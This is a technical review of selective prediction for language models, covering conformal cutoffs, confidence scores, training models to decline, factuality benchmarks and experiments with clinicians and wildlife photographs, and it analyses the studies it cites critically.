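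In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set one cutoff to keep errors under a 10% limit, using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard school science questions. When they applied it to a mix in which half the questions were hard, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for the model Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B.

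The size of the effect depends partly on the definition of difficulty. A question counted as hard if the model's own confidence was low, so the new mix of questions was bound to cause problems for a cutoff based on that confidence. When another model's confidence defined difficulty, the figures were 31% and 36%.

Even when the mix was unchanged, errors exceeded the limit in 9 to 11% of trials, about twice the 5% that the method is supposed to allow. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but the exact bound already accounts for sample size. A more likely reason is that they tried 100 cutoffs without correcting for the search. Chance variation in the test questions probably added some apparent failures too.

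Separate cutoffs for easy, medium and hard questions eliminated the failures for both models under the changed mix. The full method arranges groups in a hierarchy, such as all questions, then subjects, then levels of difficulty within a subject, and sets a cutoff for each group with a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups. If an answer fails its own group's cutoff, or the group is too small to have one, the system tries the cutoff for the broader group. When the mix did not change, the full method reduced failures to zero in 500 trials for both models, but the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama-3.1-8B.

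Most of that improvement came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues tried a single stricter cutoff that left the same number of questions answered as their group method, it protected the groups about as well in five of six comparisons. But an operator wouldn't know in advance how strict to make the single cutoff, while the group method finds a safe level automatically.

The method needs enough labelled questions in every group, and Salem and colleagues set the minimum at 30. Dividing each of 57 subjects into three levels of difficulty would create 171 groups, and an ordinary calibration set would have too few questions for most of them. Applying the same error limit to every group can also lead to very unequal refusal rates, since groups with more errors get more refusals. A medical chatbot could meet the same limit for common and rare diseases by refusing most questions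 about the rare ones.

### Limits on errors in long answers

A cutoff for whole answers works poorly when the answers are long. If biographies make 50 claims each, and every claim has an independent 98% chance of being right, only 36% of the biographies will be free of errors.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested removing doubtful claims from the output of systems that search for documents in several rounds before answering. They aimed for 95% of answers to contain no unsupported claims. Depending on the model and question set, 95.8 to 97.2% of answers met this standard after filtering, compared with 56 to 76% before.

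But empty answers also count as successes, the problem that Chen and colleagues found, and only 9.7 to 51.4% of answers had any content left. Of those, as few as 72% were fully supported. The test had only 60 questions from each source, but a larger test would have the same problem because it comes from the definition of success. An operator who wants reliable answers should apply the error limit only to answers that still have content.

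Goren and colleagues use the term Selective Abstraction for making claims vaguer instead of removing them. To compare the two approaches, they measured how much information a vaguer claim keeps. They scored each description by counting how many people in Wikidata, a public database, fit it, with fewer matches giving a higher score. "Born in London" fits about 20,000 of 12.4 million people and scores 0.39, while "born in England" fits about 135,000 and scores 0.28. Changing London to England therefore keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

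The tests covered five models, each given 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. The summary measure is the area under a curve of errors against information kept, so a smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information. Compared with removal, Selective Abstraction reduced this area by an average of 21% for the biographies and 13% for the other questions. The largest reduction was 36%, for biographies by GPT-5.2.

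One method chooses the cutoff using a labelled sample of claims. For each claim, it finds the lowest cutoff at which the surviving version of the claim is correct. To aim for a 10% error rate, it sorts these cutoffs from lowest to highest and uses the one about 90% of the way along. In tests, the average error rate was close to the target, though error rates varied somewhat between samples.

This guarantee is weaker than a strict limit because the error rate can miss the target by a small margin in either direction. It also assumes that claims are exchangeable. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get many claims in one biography wrong, so 50 claims from one text provide less evidence than 50 claims from 50 texts.

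Vaguer text can be more accurate and still less useful. Goren and colleagues had another AI model compare 100 pairs of original and edited answers, without labels showing which was which. It chose the edited answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. For answers by GPT-5.2, however, it chose the original in 12 of 20 pairs and the edited version in only 3. In many of those 12, the two versions were about equally correct and the original had more detail. A human judge agreed with the AI model's choice on 25 of 30 pairs, but real users may react differently to vague passages.

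High cutoffs can make an answer almost meaningless. At 95%, a long forecast about social media in 2035 shrank to one sentence saying that users would meet online and "interact with software systems created by technology".

### Where the guarantees stop

The guarantees depend on conditions staying the same after calibration. Chen and colleagues list ordinary changes that can break this assumption, including differently phrased questions, a new language model and new software for splitting text into claims.

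Even a new instruction to the same model can push errors over the limit. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, the error rate was 20.3% with a cutoff calibrated for a 10% limit. Asking for formal wording did not have this effect. Recalibrating for the step-by-step instruction lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.

Changing a model's settings after calibration may also make a cutoff less reliable. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) studied a related guarantee, in which a system returns a set of possible answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. They varied the models' numerical precision and temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities. The sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time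 when calibration and use had the same settings, but only 63.9% on average when the settings differed, and 50.8% in the worst case. These figures are for one combination of settings in use and one set of questions. Other mismatches did little harm or made the sets more cautious than necessary.

A cutoff sometimes keeps errors under the limit on new data because the original error rate was low enough to leave a margin. *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, took cutoffs for detecting omissions that were set on one dataset and applied them to another. The error rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. The paper still recommends recalibrating on the new data, since the formal guarantee no longer applies after a transfer.

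A cutoff set on one group of questions can also be too strict for another. When Salem and colleagues applied a cutoff from harder exam questions to the science questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 29% of them. Setting the cutoff on 500 labelled science questions raised this to 70%, but 25 labelled questions were too few to support any cutoff.

The labels can be wrong too. When Salem and colleagues reversed some at random, the system became more cautious. Most answers were correct to begin with, so the reversals mostly marked correct answers as wrong. With 5% of labels reversed, the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 57%, and with 10% it fell to 9%.

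Systematic grading mistakes could instead leave the true error rate well above the limit without anyone noticing. Dong and Shinnou, for example, marked a TriviaQA answer correct if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer. A grader like that may accept an answer with the wrong year.

These limits also count every error equally, so operators still need some judgment about costs, at least to set stricter limits for dangerous topics.

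A system can also meet the limit overall while some of its answers have a higher risk of error. In the CommonsenseQA test by Wang, Ye and colleagues, loosening the cutoff added about 10 answers for every 100 questions, and 23% of the added answers were wrong. The system still easily met its 20% limit because the other answers were much more reliable.

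## Measurements of whether language models' confidence can support a cutoff

An operator can use labelled data to choose a cutoff, but the data don't improve the confidence score it is applied to. Researchers obtain these scores from language models in four main ways, and the choice of method affects both the cost of the system and the number of correct answers it has to withhold.

### Where the scores come from

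A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. The confidence score that takes the least extra computation combines the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, usually as an average so that long answers don't score lower merely for being long. The model already computes these probabilities, but not every company discloses them. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) had no access to them for two of the three main models in *I-CALM*. Token probabilities also depend on wording. If a model splits its probability between "1912" and "in 1912", neither version scores high, although both give the same year.

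The model can also judge its own draft, as in the True-or-False check that Terven and colleagues used. This takes one more pass through the model. Let z be the difference between the model's raw scores for "True" and "False" as the next word. Then

raw confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

calibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αz + β)))

where α and β come from labelled answers. If z is 2, the raw confidence is 0.88. With invented values of 0.5 for α and −0.5 for β, the calibrated confidence is 0.62.

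A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number or phrase. This works with any chatbot and requires only a few extra words, but the numbers can be coarse. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained to state its confidence and found that every value it gave was a multiple of 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.85 would have the same effect on that model as one of 0.90.

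Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. To calculate semantic entropy, the system groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If eight of ten answers name one television station and two name another, the entropy is 0.50. Ten different stations would give 2.30, and ten identical answers would give 0. The system has to generate every answer and compare their meanings, so this method takes more computation than any other in use. A model that repeats the same popular misconception ten times also has an entropy of 0, so the method can miss consistent mistakes, as Terven and colleagues note.

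The fourth method uses the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while writing. Subramani and colleagues averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens of an answer, then trained a small classifier, often called a probe, to predict from that average whether the answer was right. A probe adds little computation once trained, but it requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial chatbot usually lack.

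Subramani and colleagues tested probes on six models with a measure that averages the value of the resulting decisions over all possible cutoffs. A perfect score is 1, but for a model that is right half the time, assigning 50% confidence to every answer scores 0.75, so the useful range is narrow. On multiple-choice exam questions, the best probe scored 0.83, compared with 0.72 for raw token probabilities and 0.79 for the best alternative. The gain was larger when models had to call software tools, where the best probe scored 0.88, raw token probabilities 0.53 and the best alternative 0.78. On summaries of scientific papers, the gain nearly disappeared, with 0.78 for the best probes and 0.77 for the alternative.

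*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence scores on three open models and three sets of factual questions, with each cutoff set to withhold the same number of answers. Of the withheld answers, 59% were wrong when the score was based on token probabilities and 85% when it was based on semantic entropy. The published figures imply that somewhat more than half of all answers were wrong, so token probabilities did only slightly better than withholding answers at random.

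No method works best for every model and kind of question, so an operator has to test the candidate scores on its own model and kind of question. Zhang and colleagues found probes the most consistent, but semantic entropy did better for one model on two of the three question sets. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, where each answer was a single digit, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but only 0.62 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. A probe on Gemma's activations did no better, at 0.59.

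### Models told the price of a mistake

If a model can usefully estimate its own confidence, the simplest design would be to tell it the penalty for an error and let it choose whether to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this design in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, using a procedure called RiskEval. The prompt gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and the penalty for a wrong answer varied from 0 to 100 points. By the penalty formula, the model should answer only if its confidence is at least 50% when the penalty is 1, and at least 99% when the penalty is 100.

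The ten models, all released by the end of 2025, answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many disciplines), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They kept answering almost every question, however high the penalty for a wrong answer. Their stated confidence did not change with the penalty, so it was still available for deciding whether to answer. Telling the models to use it for that decision made almost no difference.

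Wang, Zhou and colleagues then decided for the models whether to answer, withholding any answer whose stated confidence was below the cutoff from the formula. The table shows some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, with points scaled by the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Points when the model decides | Points with an outside cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
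| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

The outside cutoff improved all ten models' scores on this exam, but this is weaker evidence that their confidence is useful than the paper claims. Much of the improvement probably came from answering fewer questions. Even with the cutoff, every model scored below 0, the score for declining every question. The models' stated confidence was far too high, so wrong answers still passed strict cutoffs.

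### Evidence that confidence does drive declining

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its design follows experiments that infer how sure animals are from whether they take a test or opt out of it. The researchers gave four models 1,000 factual questions, each converted to multiple choice with four options.

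The models first answered multiple-choice questions without an option to decline, so that option could not affect the measure of their confidence. They then got the same questions with a fifth option, which was to decline. GPT-4o declined 57% of them. For every additional 10 percentage points of confidence in the first round, its chance of declining in the second fell by about 12 percentage points. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or topic.

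A correlation like this could have some other cause, so the researchers also changed the confidence directly. They averaged Gemma's activations over 25 questions it answered with high confidence, and over 25 it answered with low confidence. They then added the difference between the two averages to the activations on 500 new questions to raise confidence, or subtracted it to lower confidence. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence. About two thirds of this effect came through a shift of probability from the "decline" option to the real answers.

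In the last phase, the researchers stated the threshold in the prompt, and the models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. GPT-4o was much more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time even though the stated threshold was 46%.

### How both results can hold

The *Causal Evidence* study explains which questions a model declines, while RiskEval measures whether the number it declines changes with the penalty for wrong answers. A model that declined the two questions in every hundred it was least certain about, whatever the penalty, would fit both results.

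The prompts also differed. RiskEval stated penalties, which a model has to convert into a cutoff. The other study stated the cutoff itself and offered a model help from an "oracle" if it declined to answer. In that study, the prompt without a cutoff included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

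The results also depend on the choice of models and wording. The researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of questions. Gemma hardly responded to the stated thresholds until they tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and kept the one that produced the most declining at the top threshold. These choices are sensible for studying how declining works, but they leave open whether a given model will follow a given threshold. Results from Terven and colleagues suggest that it may not. They trained one model with rewards that depended on the stated threshold, and raising that threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions it answered by only two percentage points. The drop was the same in a control model whose rewards did not depend on the threshold.

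Even when models decline in line with their confidence, they can withhold many answers for little gain in accuracy. GPT-4o got 64% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it answered 43% of them and got 69% of those right. If its confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.90 and roughly bell-shaped distributions, a cutoff applied outside the model that answered the same share would get about 94% right. This is a rough estimate, and the misleading prompt may have hurt GPT-4o's choices. Still, the gap is large enough to favour reading the score and applying the cutoff outside the model.

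### Asking for caution in the prompt

A better prompt may narrow that gap. Zong and colleagues propose I-CALM, a method in which the prompt requests the model's confidence, states the points for each outcome and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and declining earned 0.4, so answering had a higher expected score than declining only above 70% confidence.

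After each refusal, Zong and colleagues asked the model for its best guess to see which refusals had withheld a correct answer. The table compares I-CALM with a cutoff applied outside the model to its stated confidence. The cutoff was set so that the model answered the same share of questions under both methods. The questions came from PopQA, a collection that includes many obscure facts.

| Model | Questions answered | Errors among answers: I-CALM | Errors among answers: outside cutoff | Correct answers withheld: I-CALM | Correct answers withheld: outside cutoff |
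|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 35.5% | 32.3% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 32.2% | 33.0% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 51.5% | 57.1% | 19.5% | 36.1% |

Zong and colleagues report that, on average, I-CALM withheld answers 28.7% more accurately than the outside cutoff. Nearly all of this average gain comes from Llama, a small model from 2024. I-CALM did slightly better than the cutoff for Gemini and slightly worse for GPT-5 mini.

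The common instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain had much less predictable effects. With it, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions and withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right, while Gemini answered 70% and withheld 16%. Llama answered 0.2%, too few to be useful. An operator who keeps such a prompt when changing models could turn a helpful chatbot into one that refuses almost everything.

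GPT-5 mini responded to the payoffs in a way that was inconsistent with maximizing expected value. In a version of the prompt without the five principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 left the error rate almost unchanged, at 42.5% compared with 41.8%, which is consistent with RiskEval's results. Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 to 40 cut the error rate to 28.5%, but the share of correct answers withheld rose from 10% to 32%. At that reward, declining is worth 40 times as much as a right answer, so the best policy is to decline every question, yet the reported rates imply that GPT-5 mini still answered about 43% of them. Payoffs in a prompt can make a model more or less cautious, but an operator can't rely on the model to act on their numerical values.

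### Training a model to decline

Training could make a model follow confidence targets more reliably, but it did not in one experiment using reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes several responses to each question, each response receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, put a randomly chosen confidence target in each prompt and set the penalty for mistakes to match it. The trained model did not adjust its behavior to the target and declined to answer too often even when the target was zero.

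They had more success by training the model to state its confidence and applying the cutoff afterwards. The reward for stating confidence p was 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. They derived this by averaging the earlier reward over all possible cutoffs. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the answer's chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the average reward is 0.49 for stating 0.7, 0.45 for stating 0.5 and 0.40 for stating 1.

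The model has 4 billion parameters and was trained only on mathematics. On a very hard mathematics test, its stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.90 after training, compared with 0.72 before training and 0.71 for GPT-5, which solved many more of the problems. On SimpleQA, which consists of obscure factual questions, the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, but its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to a different kind of question.

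He and colleagues worked out why the original attempt to train on stated targets had failed. The usual algorithm takes the reward for each response, subtracts the average for all responses to the same question, and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers to a question and declines four times. A wrong answer costs 1 point for a 50% target and 9 points for a 90% target. After the division, each wrong answer counts as −1 and each refusal as +1 in both cases, so the training signal is identical. The size of the penalty can affect training only when the responses to a question include right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and this was rare.

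They solved this by no longer dividing, so wrong responses in the example count as −0.5 for the lower target and −4.5 for the higher one. To keep the high targets from dominating, they also shrank all rewards at those targets, by more as training went on. The resulting model, again with 4 billion parameters, declined 19% of questions at a target of 10% and 49% at a target of 90%, averaged over eight tests. The accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%.

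The model responded to the target but missed the highest one by about nine points. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, its accuracy fell short by an average of 38 points across all the targets. Training a model to state its confidence and then applying an outside cutoff gave about the same error rate as training on targets when the same share of questions was answered. The main advantage of training on targets was finer control, because the target could be adjusted in steps of one percentage point.

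Training can also teach a model to leave out the parts of an answer it can't produce reliably. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) split models' own responses into single statements or reasoning steps and checked them against reference information. They deleted the wrong ones or replaced them with "Unsure from Here", then trained the models on the edited text. In one Llama 3 70B model tuned for high correctness, the share of correct statements rose from 51% to 87% across biographies, mathematics, coding and medicine, but its responses were only 53% as complete as those from ordinary training.

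*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* measured correctness and completeness together and found that the benefit of its training varied by subject. The combined score rose from 0.26 to 0.33 for biographies, stayed at 0.68 for mathematics and fell from 0.44 to 0.41 for coding. A cutoff that removed the same amount of text might have done as well, so these figures alone are not enough to conclude that the training improves the choice of what to leave out.

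### Training compared with an outside cutoff

A model trained to decline may make fewer errors because it declines the right questions or because the same training has taught it to answer better. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects. Let r₀ be the error rate before any withholding and c the share of questions answered afterwards. Let A be the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of answers shown, and let W be the share of withheld questions on which the original answer was wrong. Then

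error rate = r₀/c − A − W × (1 − c)/c

In the example of 100 answers with 20 errors, the cutoff withheld 30 answers, half of which were wrong. The formula gives an error rate among the remaining answers of 0.2/0.7 − 0 − 0.5 × 0.3/0.7, or about 7%. If training had also corrected two of the remaining errors, the rate would be about 4%, although the system would be no better at choosing what to withhold.

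Zhang and colleagues examined TruthRL, a training method that rewards a model for right answers, penalises it for wrong ones and gives nothing for declining. Of the questions the trained model declined, the original model had got an average of 84.3% wrong. When the original model declined questions using a semantic-entropy cutoff instead, the figure was 84.6%. The TruthRL model still made fewer errors, but only because the training had improved its answers.

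They therefore trained a model purely to answer correctly and added an external cutoff. The table shows error rates averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set. Each row compares methods that answer the same share of questions. The cutoffs use probes.

| Method trained to decline | Its error rate | Cutoff on the unchanged model | Cutoff on the model trained for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
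| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning, which trains on examples labelled "I don't know", and UCPO, a newer reinforcement-learning method, both did worse than a cutoff on a model with no extra training. A cutoff on the accuracy-trained model beat TruthRL, but by a small and uneven margin. It had fewer errors in 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for declining. Most of the gain came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model among the three models tested. All three had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

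Terven and colleagues' experiments allow another comparison between methods at similar answer rates. One of their models trained by reinforcement learning answered 31.0% of TriviaQA questions, and 25.7% of its answers were wrong. When the separately trained scorer described earlier checked the original model's answers, that model answered about the same share of questions, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong. Each scorer took about 40 minutes to train, and each reinforcement-learning run took about two hours. But the scorer was trained on four times as many questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The automatic grading was also too strict. In a sample chosen for review, a person judged 40 of the 62 answers marked wrong to be right, though correcting these labels did not remove the scorer's advantage.

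An outside cutoff is also much easier to change. The three versions of TruthRL answered nearly the same share of questions, within five percentage points in eight of nine cases. An operator can move the cutoff in either direction on an ordinary model, but adding one to a TruthRL model can only make it answer fewer questions. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy training often weakened a model's own confidence signals, but retraining the probe largely restored the ability to pick out errors.

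### What factual tests show about the newest models

Most of these experiments used small or older models. Public tests cover newer ones, but they record only what a model answers when it can decline. One such test is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark launched in November 2025 by Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models. Scores range from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it and declining has no effect. The best models at launch scored slightly above 0, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

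Scores have risen a great deal since then. In Artificial Analysis's results from before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting answered 67% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 43. It therefore got about 24% wrong and declined about 9%, so roughly a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong, on questions chosen to be difficult.

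Artificial Analysis reports that Fable 5.2 reached 79% accuracy on version 1.1 of the test, so it got at most 21% of the questions wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Fable 5.2 on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026).

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%. The rate alone cannot show whether they declined nearly every time they would otherwise have been wrong or declined often in general. In the earlier results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that knows little can get an excellent rate by declining almost every question.

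High accuracy doesn't guarantee a usable confidence score. In Wu and colleagues' tests on SimpleQA, whose ranking of models is now out of date, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.5% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 43.8%. But the AUROC of Gemini's stated confidence was 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, while GPT-5's was 0.84, so a cutoff would have worked far better on GPT-5.

AA-Omniscience cannot count false refusals because nobody sees what a model would have answered had it not declined. AbstentionBench, which also tests whether models decline, includes questions that lack necessary information or contain a false premise. Declining those questions withholds nothing useful, so doing well on them doesn't show how many correct answers a cautious model would withhold from users. Operators can measure this by saving the draft answers their cutoff withholds and grading a sample,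 or by requiring the model to give its best guess, as Zong and colleagues did.

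## Experiments that hide a system's prediction from a human decision-maker

Researchers have tested whether people decide better without a system's doubtful answers by giving them cases with known correct answers and hiding some of the predictions.

The systems in these experiments are classifiers, which assign a case to a category. Participants can see the evidence, such as a photograph or a patient's test results, so they can form their own judgment when the system shows nothing. Someone asking a chatbot about an obscure television series usually can't do this, so refusals may do more harm in that case than these experiments suggest.

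*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) distinguishes systems that take over some decisions from systems that only control what a person sees. For example, a system that sorts most wildlife photographs by itself and sends the rest to volunteers takes over decisions, while a hospital system that hides a doubtful prediction leaves every decision to the clinician.

### Wildlife photographs

About seven in ten photographs taken by motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contain no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used an AI model to score each photograph for the presence of an animal. The system deferred to a person when the score fell in an uncertain middle range, which happened for 1,297 of about 150,000 test photographs. The model classified 57.7% of these correctly, compared with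 97.8% of the rest, so its score was a good guide to where it would fail.

The experiment used 80 of the deferred photographs, chosen so that the model was right about half of them. After learning about the model and its deferrals and practising on ten examples, 198 participants recruited online judged whether each photograph contained an animal. Each photograph came with the model's prediction, a notice that the model had deferred, both, or neither. Every participant saw 20 photographs in each of these four conditions, and the researchers did not tell participants that the model had deferred on all 80.

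| What came with the photograph | Photographs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Neither | 58.4% |
| Notice of deferral only | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | About 56.5% |
| Notice and prediction | About 59% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. People did best when they saw only the notice, and its advantage over no message was statistically significant. Showing the prediction as well removed most of that advantage.

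The predictions lowered accuracy overall because the wrong ones reduced it more than the right ones raised it. When the model was wrong, showing its prediction without a notice cut participants' accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. When the model was right, its prediction raised accuracy by only 5.1 points.

Wrong predictions affected accuracy more than right ones because more people disagreed with them to begin with, not because people found them more convincing. With no message, participants' judgments matched the model's on 69.6% of the photographs it got right and 44.9% of those it got wrong. A right prediction could therefore improve at most about 30% of judgments, while a wrong one could worsen up to about 55%. Dividing the changes in accuracy by these shares gives about one in six in both cases, so people who disagreed with the model were about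 equally likely to switch whether it was right or wrong.

If these effects stay the same, showing predictions improves accuracy only when more than about 63% of them are right, because 0.63 × 5.1 is about equal to 0.37 × 8.7. The experiment set this share at 50%, but it was 57.7% among all the photographs on which the system deferred. At 57.7%, showing the predictions would lower accuracy by only about 0.7 points under the same assumption, so the case for hiding them is weaker in ordinary use than in the experiment.

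Participants also followed the model more when they were unsure. Showing the prediction moved about 12% of low-confidence judgments towards it, compared with about 5% of high-confidence ones. A cutoff withholds predictions on hard cases, which are often the ones where people would rely on them most.

However, participants who saw no prediction were right only 50.5% of the time on the photographs that the model got wrong. Individual volunteers had correctly labelled about 96% of a broader set of photographs, so the ones the model got wrong were also harder for people. Estimating the benefit of deferral from people's average accuracy would therefore have greatly overstated it.

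It is less clear why the notice helped. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took it as a sign of a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but did not record how long people spent on each one. People may also have looked less carefully at photographs without a notice. They knew that the system deferred on some photographs, so they could have assumed that the others were easy. The 58.4% figure may therefore be lower than the accuracy of people who had never heard of the system.

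Bondi and colleagues doubt that the result would hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. Two experts who had worked with the Serengeti photographs took the same survey. Both did better with the notice, but the messages affected them somewhat differently from the main group.

### Clinicians and hidden diagnoses

A clinician often has to consider several diagnoses at once, and a system may be confident about only some of them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, 2025) studied this situation with 259 American clinicians. Most were physicians, and the rest were mainly physician assistants and nurse practitioners.

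The clinicians read cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, or severe difficulty breathing. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient may have any combination of them. For each case, they saw the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They then rated how likely each cause was and chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions.

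Each clinician handled nine cases:

1. The first three came without AI.
2. The clinician then read an introduction to an AI tool that gave each possible cause a score from 0 to 100.
3. In the last six cases, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw all the scores. For the other 134, the message "the model defers to you" replaced some of them.

Clinicians who would see this message had to answer a question about it beforehand. They could continue only after choosing the correct answer, which was that the tool might or might not have found the condition likely and that they should make their own assessment.

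The main analysis covers the 28 predictions that the researchers selected for hiding, nearly all of which were wrong. The table gives missed treatments as a share of the cases that needed treatment, and unneeded treatments as a share of the cases that did not. The diagnosis figures are calculated the same way.

| Outcome | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
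| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Showing the wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding them recovered 5 of those points. The remaining 7-point gap was not statistically significant. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 69% for accuracy when predictions were withheld.

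The kinds of error changed more clearly. Withholding predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the rate without AI, but missed treatments stayed 11 percentage points above the rate without AI, a statistically significant difference. Missed treatments had already risen to 41% when clinicians saw the wrong predictions, so withholding predictions did not undo that harm, but added little to it.

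Whether withholding helps therefore depends on the alternative. If half the patients need a treatment, withholding the wrong predictions instead of showing them adds about 0.5 missed treatments per 100 patients and prevents 7 unneeded ones. That is worthwhile unless a missed treatment does more than 14 times as much harm as an unneeded one. Compared with having no AI, withholding leads to more missed treatments and about the same number of unneeded ones, so clinicians would have done better on these 28 conditions without the tool.

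But removing the tool would also remove its good predictions. It made 107 other predictions, 91% of them right, which everyone using the tool saw. For the conditions they covered, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% among clinicians who saw every prediction and 83% among those for whom the tool sometimes deferred. Across all 135 predictions, accuracy was about 73% with no AI, 75% with everything shown and 77% with the bad predictions withheld. If all errors count equally, this rough calculation favors withholding, despite the missed treatments.

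### Why clinicians missed more treatments

Jabbour and colleagues propose two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had passed the test of understanding. Or the visible scores may have drawn their attention away from the conditions whose scores were hidden. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure may treat the pneumonia and think less about heart failure. Psychologists call this availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind easily.

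The diagnoses fit both explanations. Clinicians missed more of the hidden conditions than without AI, but made fewer false diagnoses of them. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 62% compared with 63%. The pattern looks more like a general reluctance to diagnose hidden conditions than a loss of skill, but the differences in missed and false diagnoses were too uncertain to confirm this.

Hiding all three predictions for a patient would help separate the two explanations. The effect should disappear if visible scores distract clinicians from hidden conditions, but remain if clinicians read the message as a negative diagnosis. Each wildlife photograph had only one prediction, so that experiment could not produce this kind of distraction.

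A third possible explanation is the order of the cases, since those without AI always came first. Fatigue or growing familiarity with the survey could have changed how readily clinicians prescribed treatment. This could help to explain why missed treatments rose by nearly the same amount whether or not clinicians saw the wrong predictions. On the conditions with accurate predictions, however, missed treatments fell slightly in the later cases. That counts against a general drift towards undertreatment, though the accurate predictions could have masked one.

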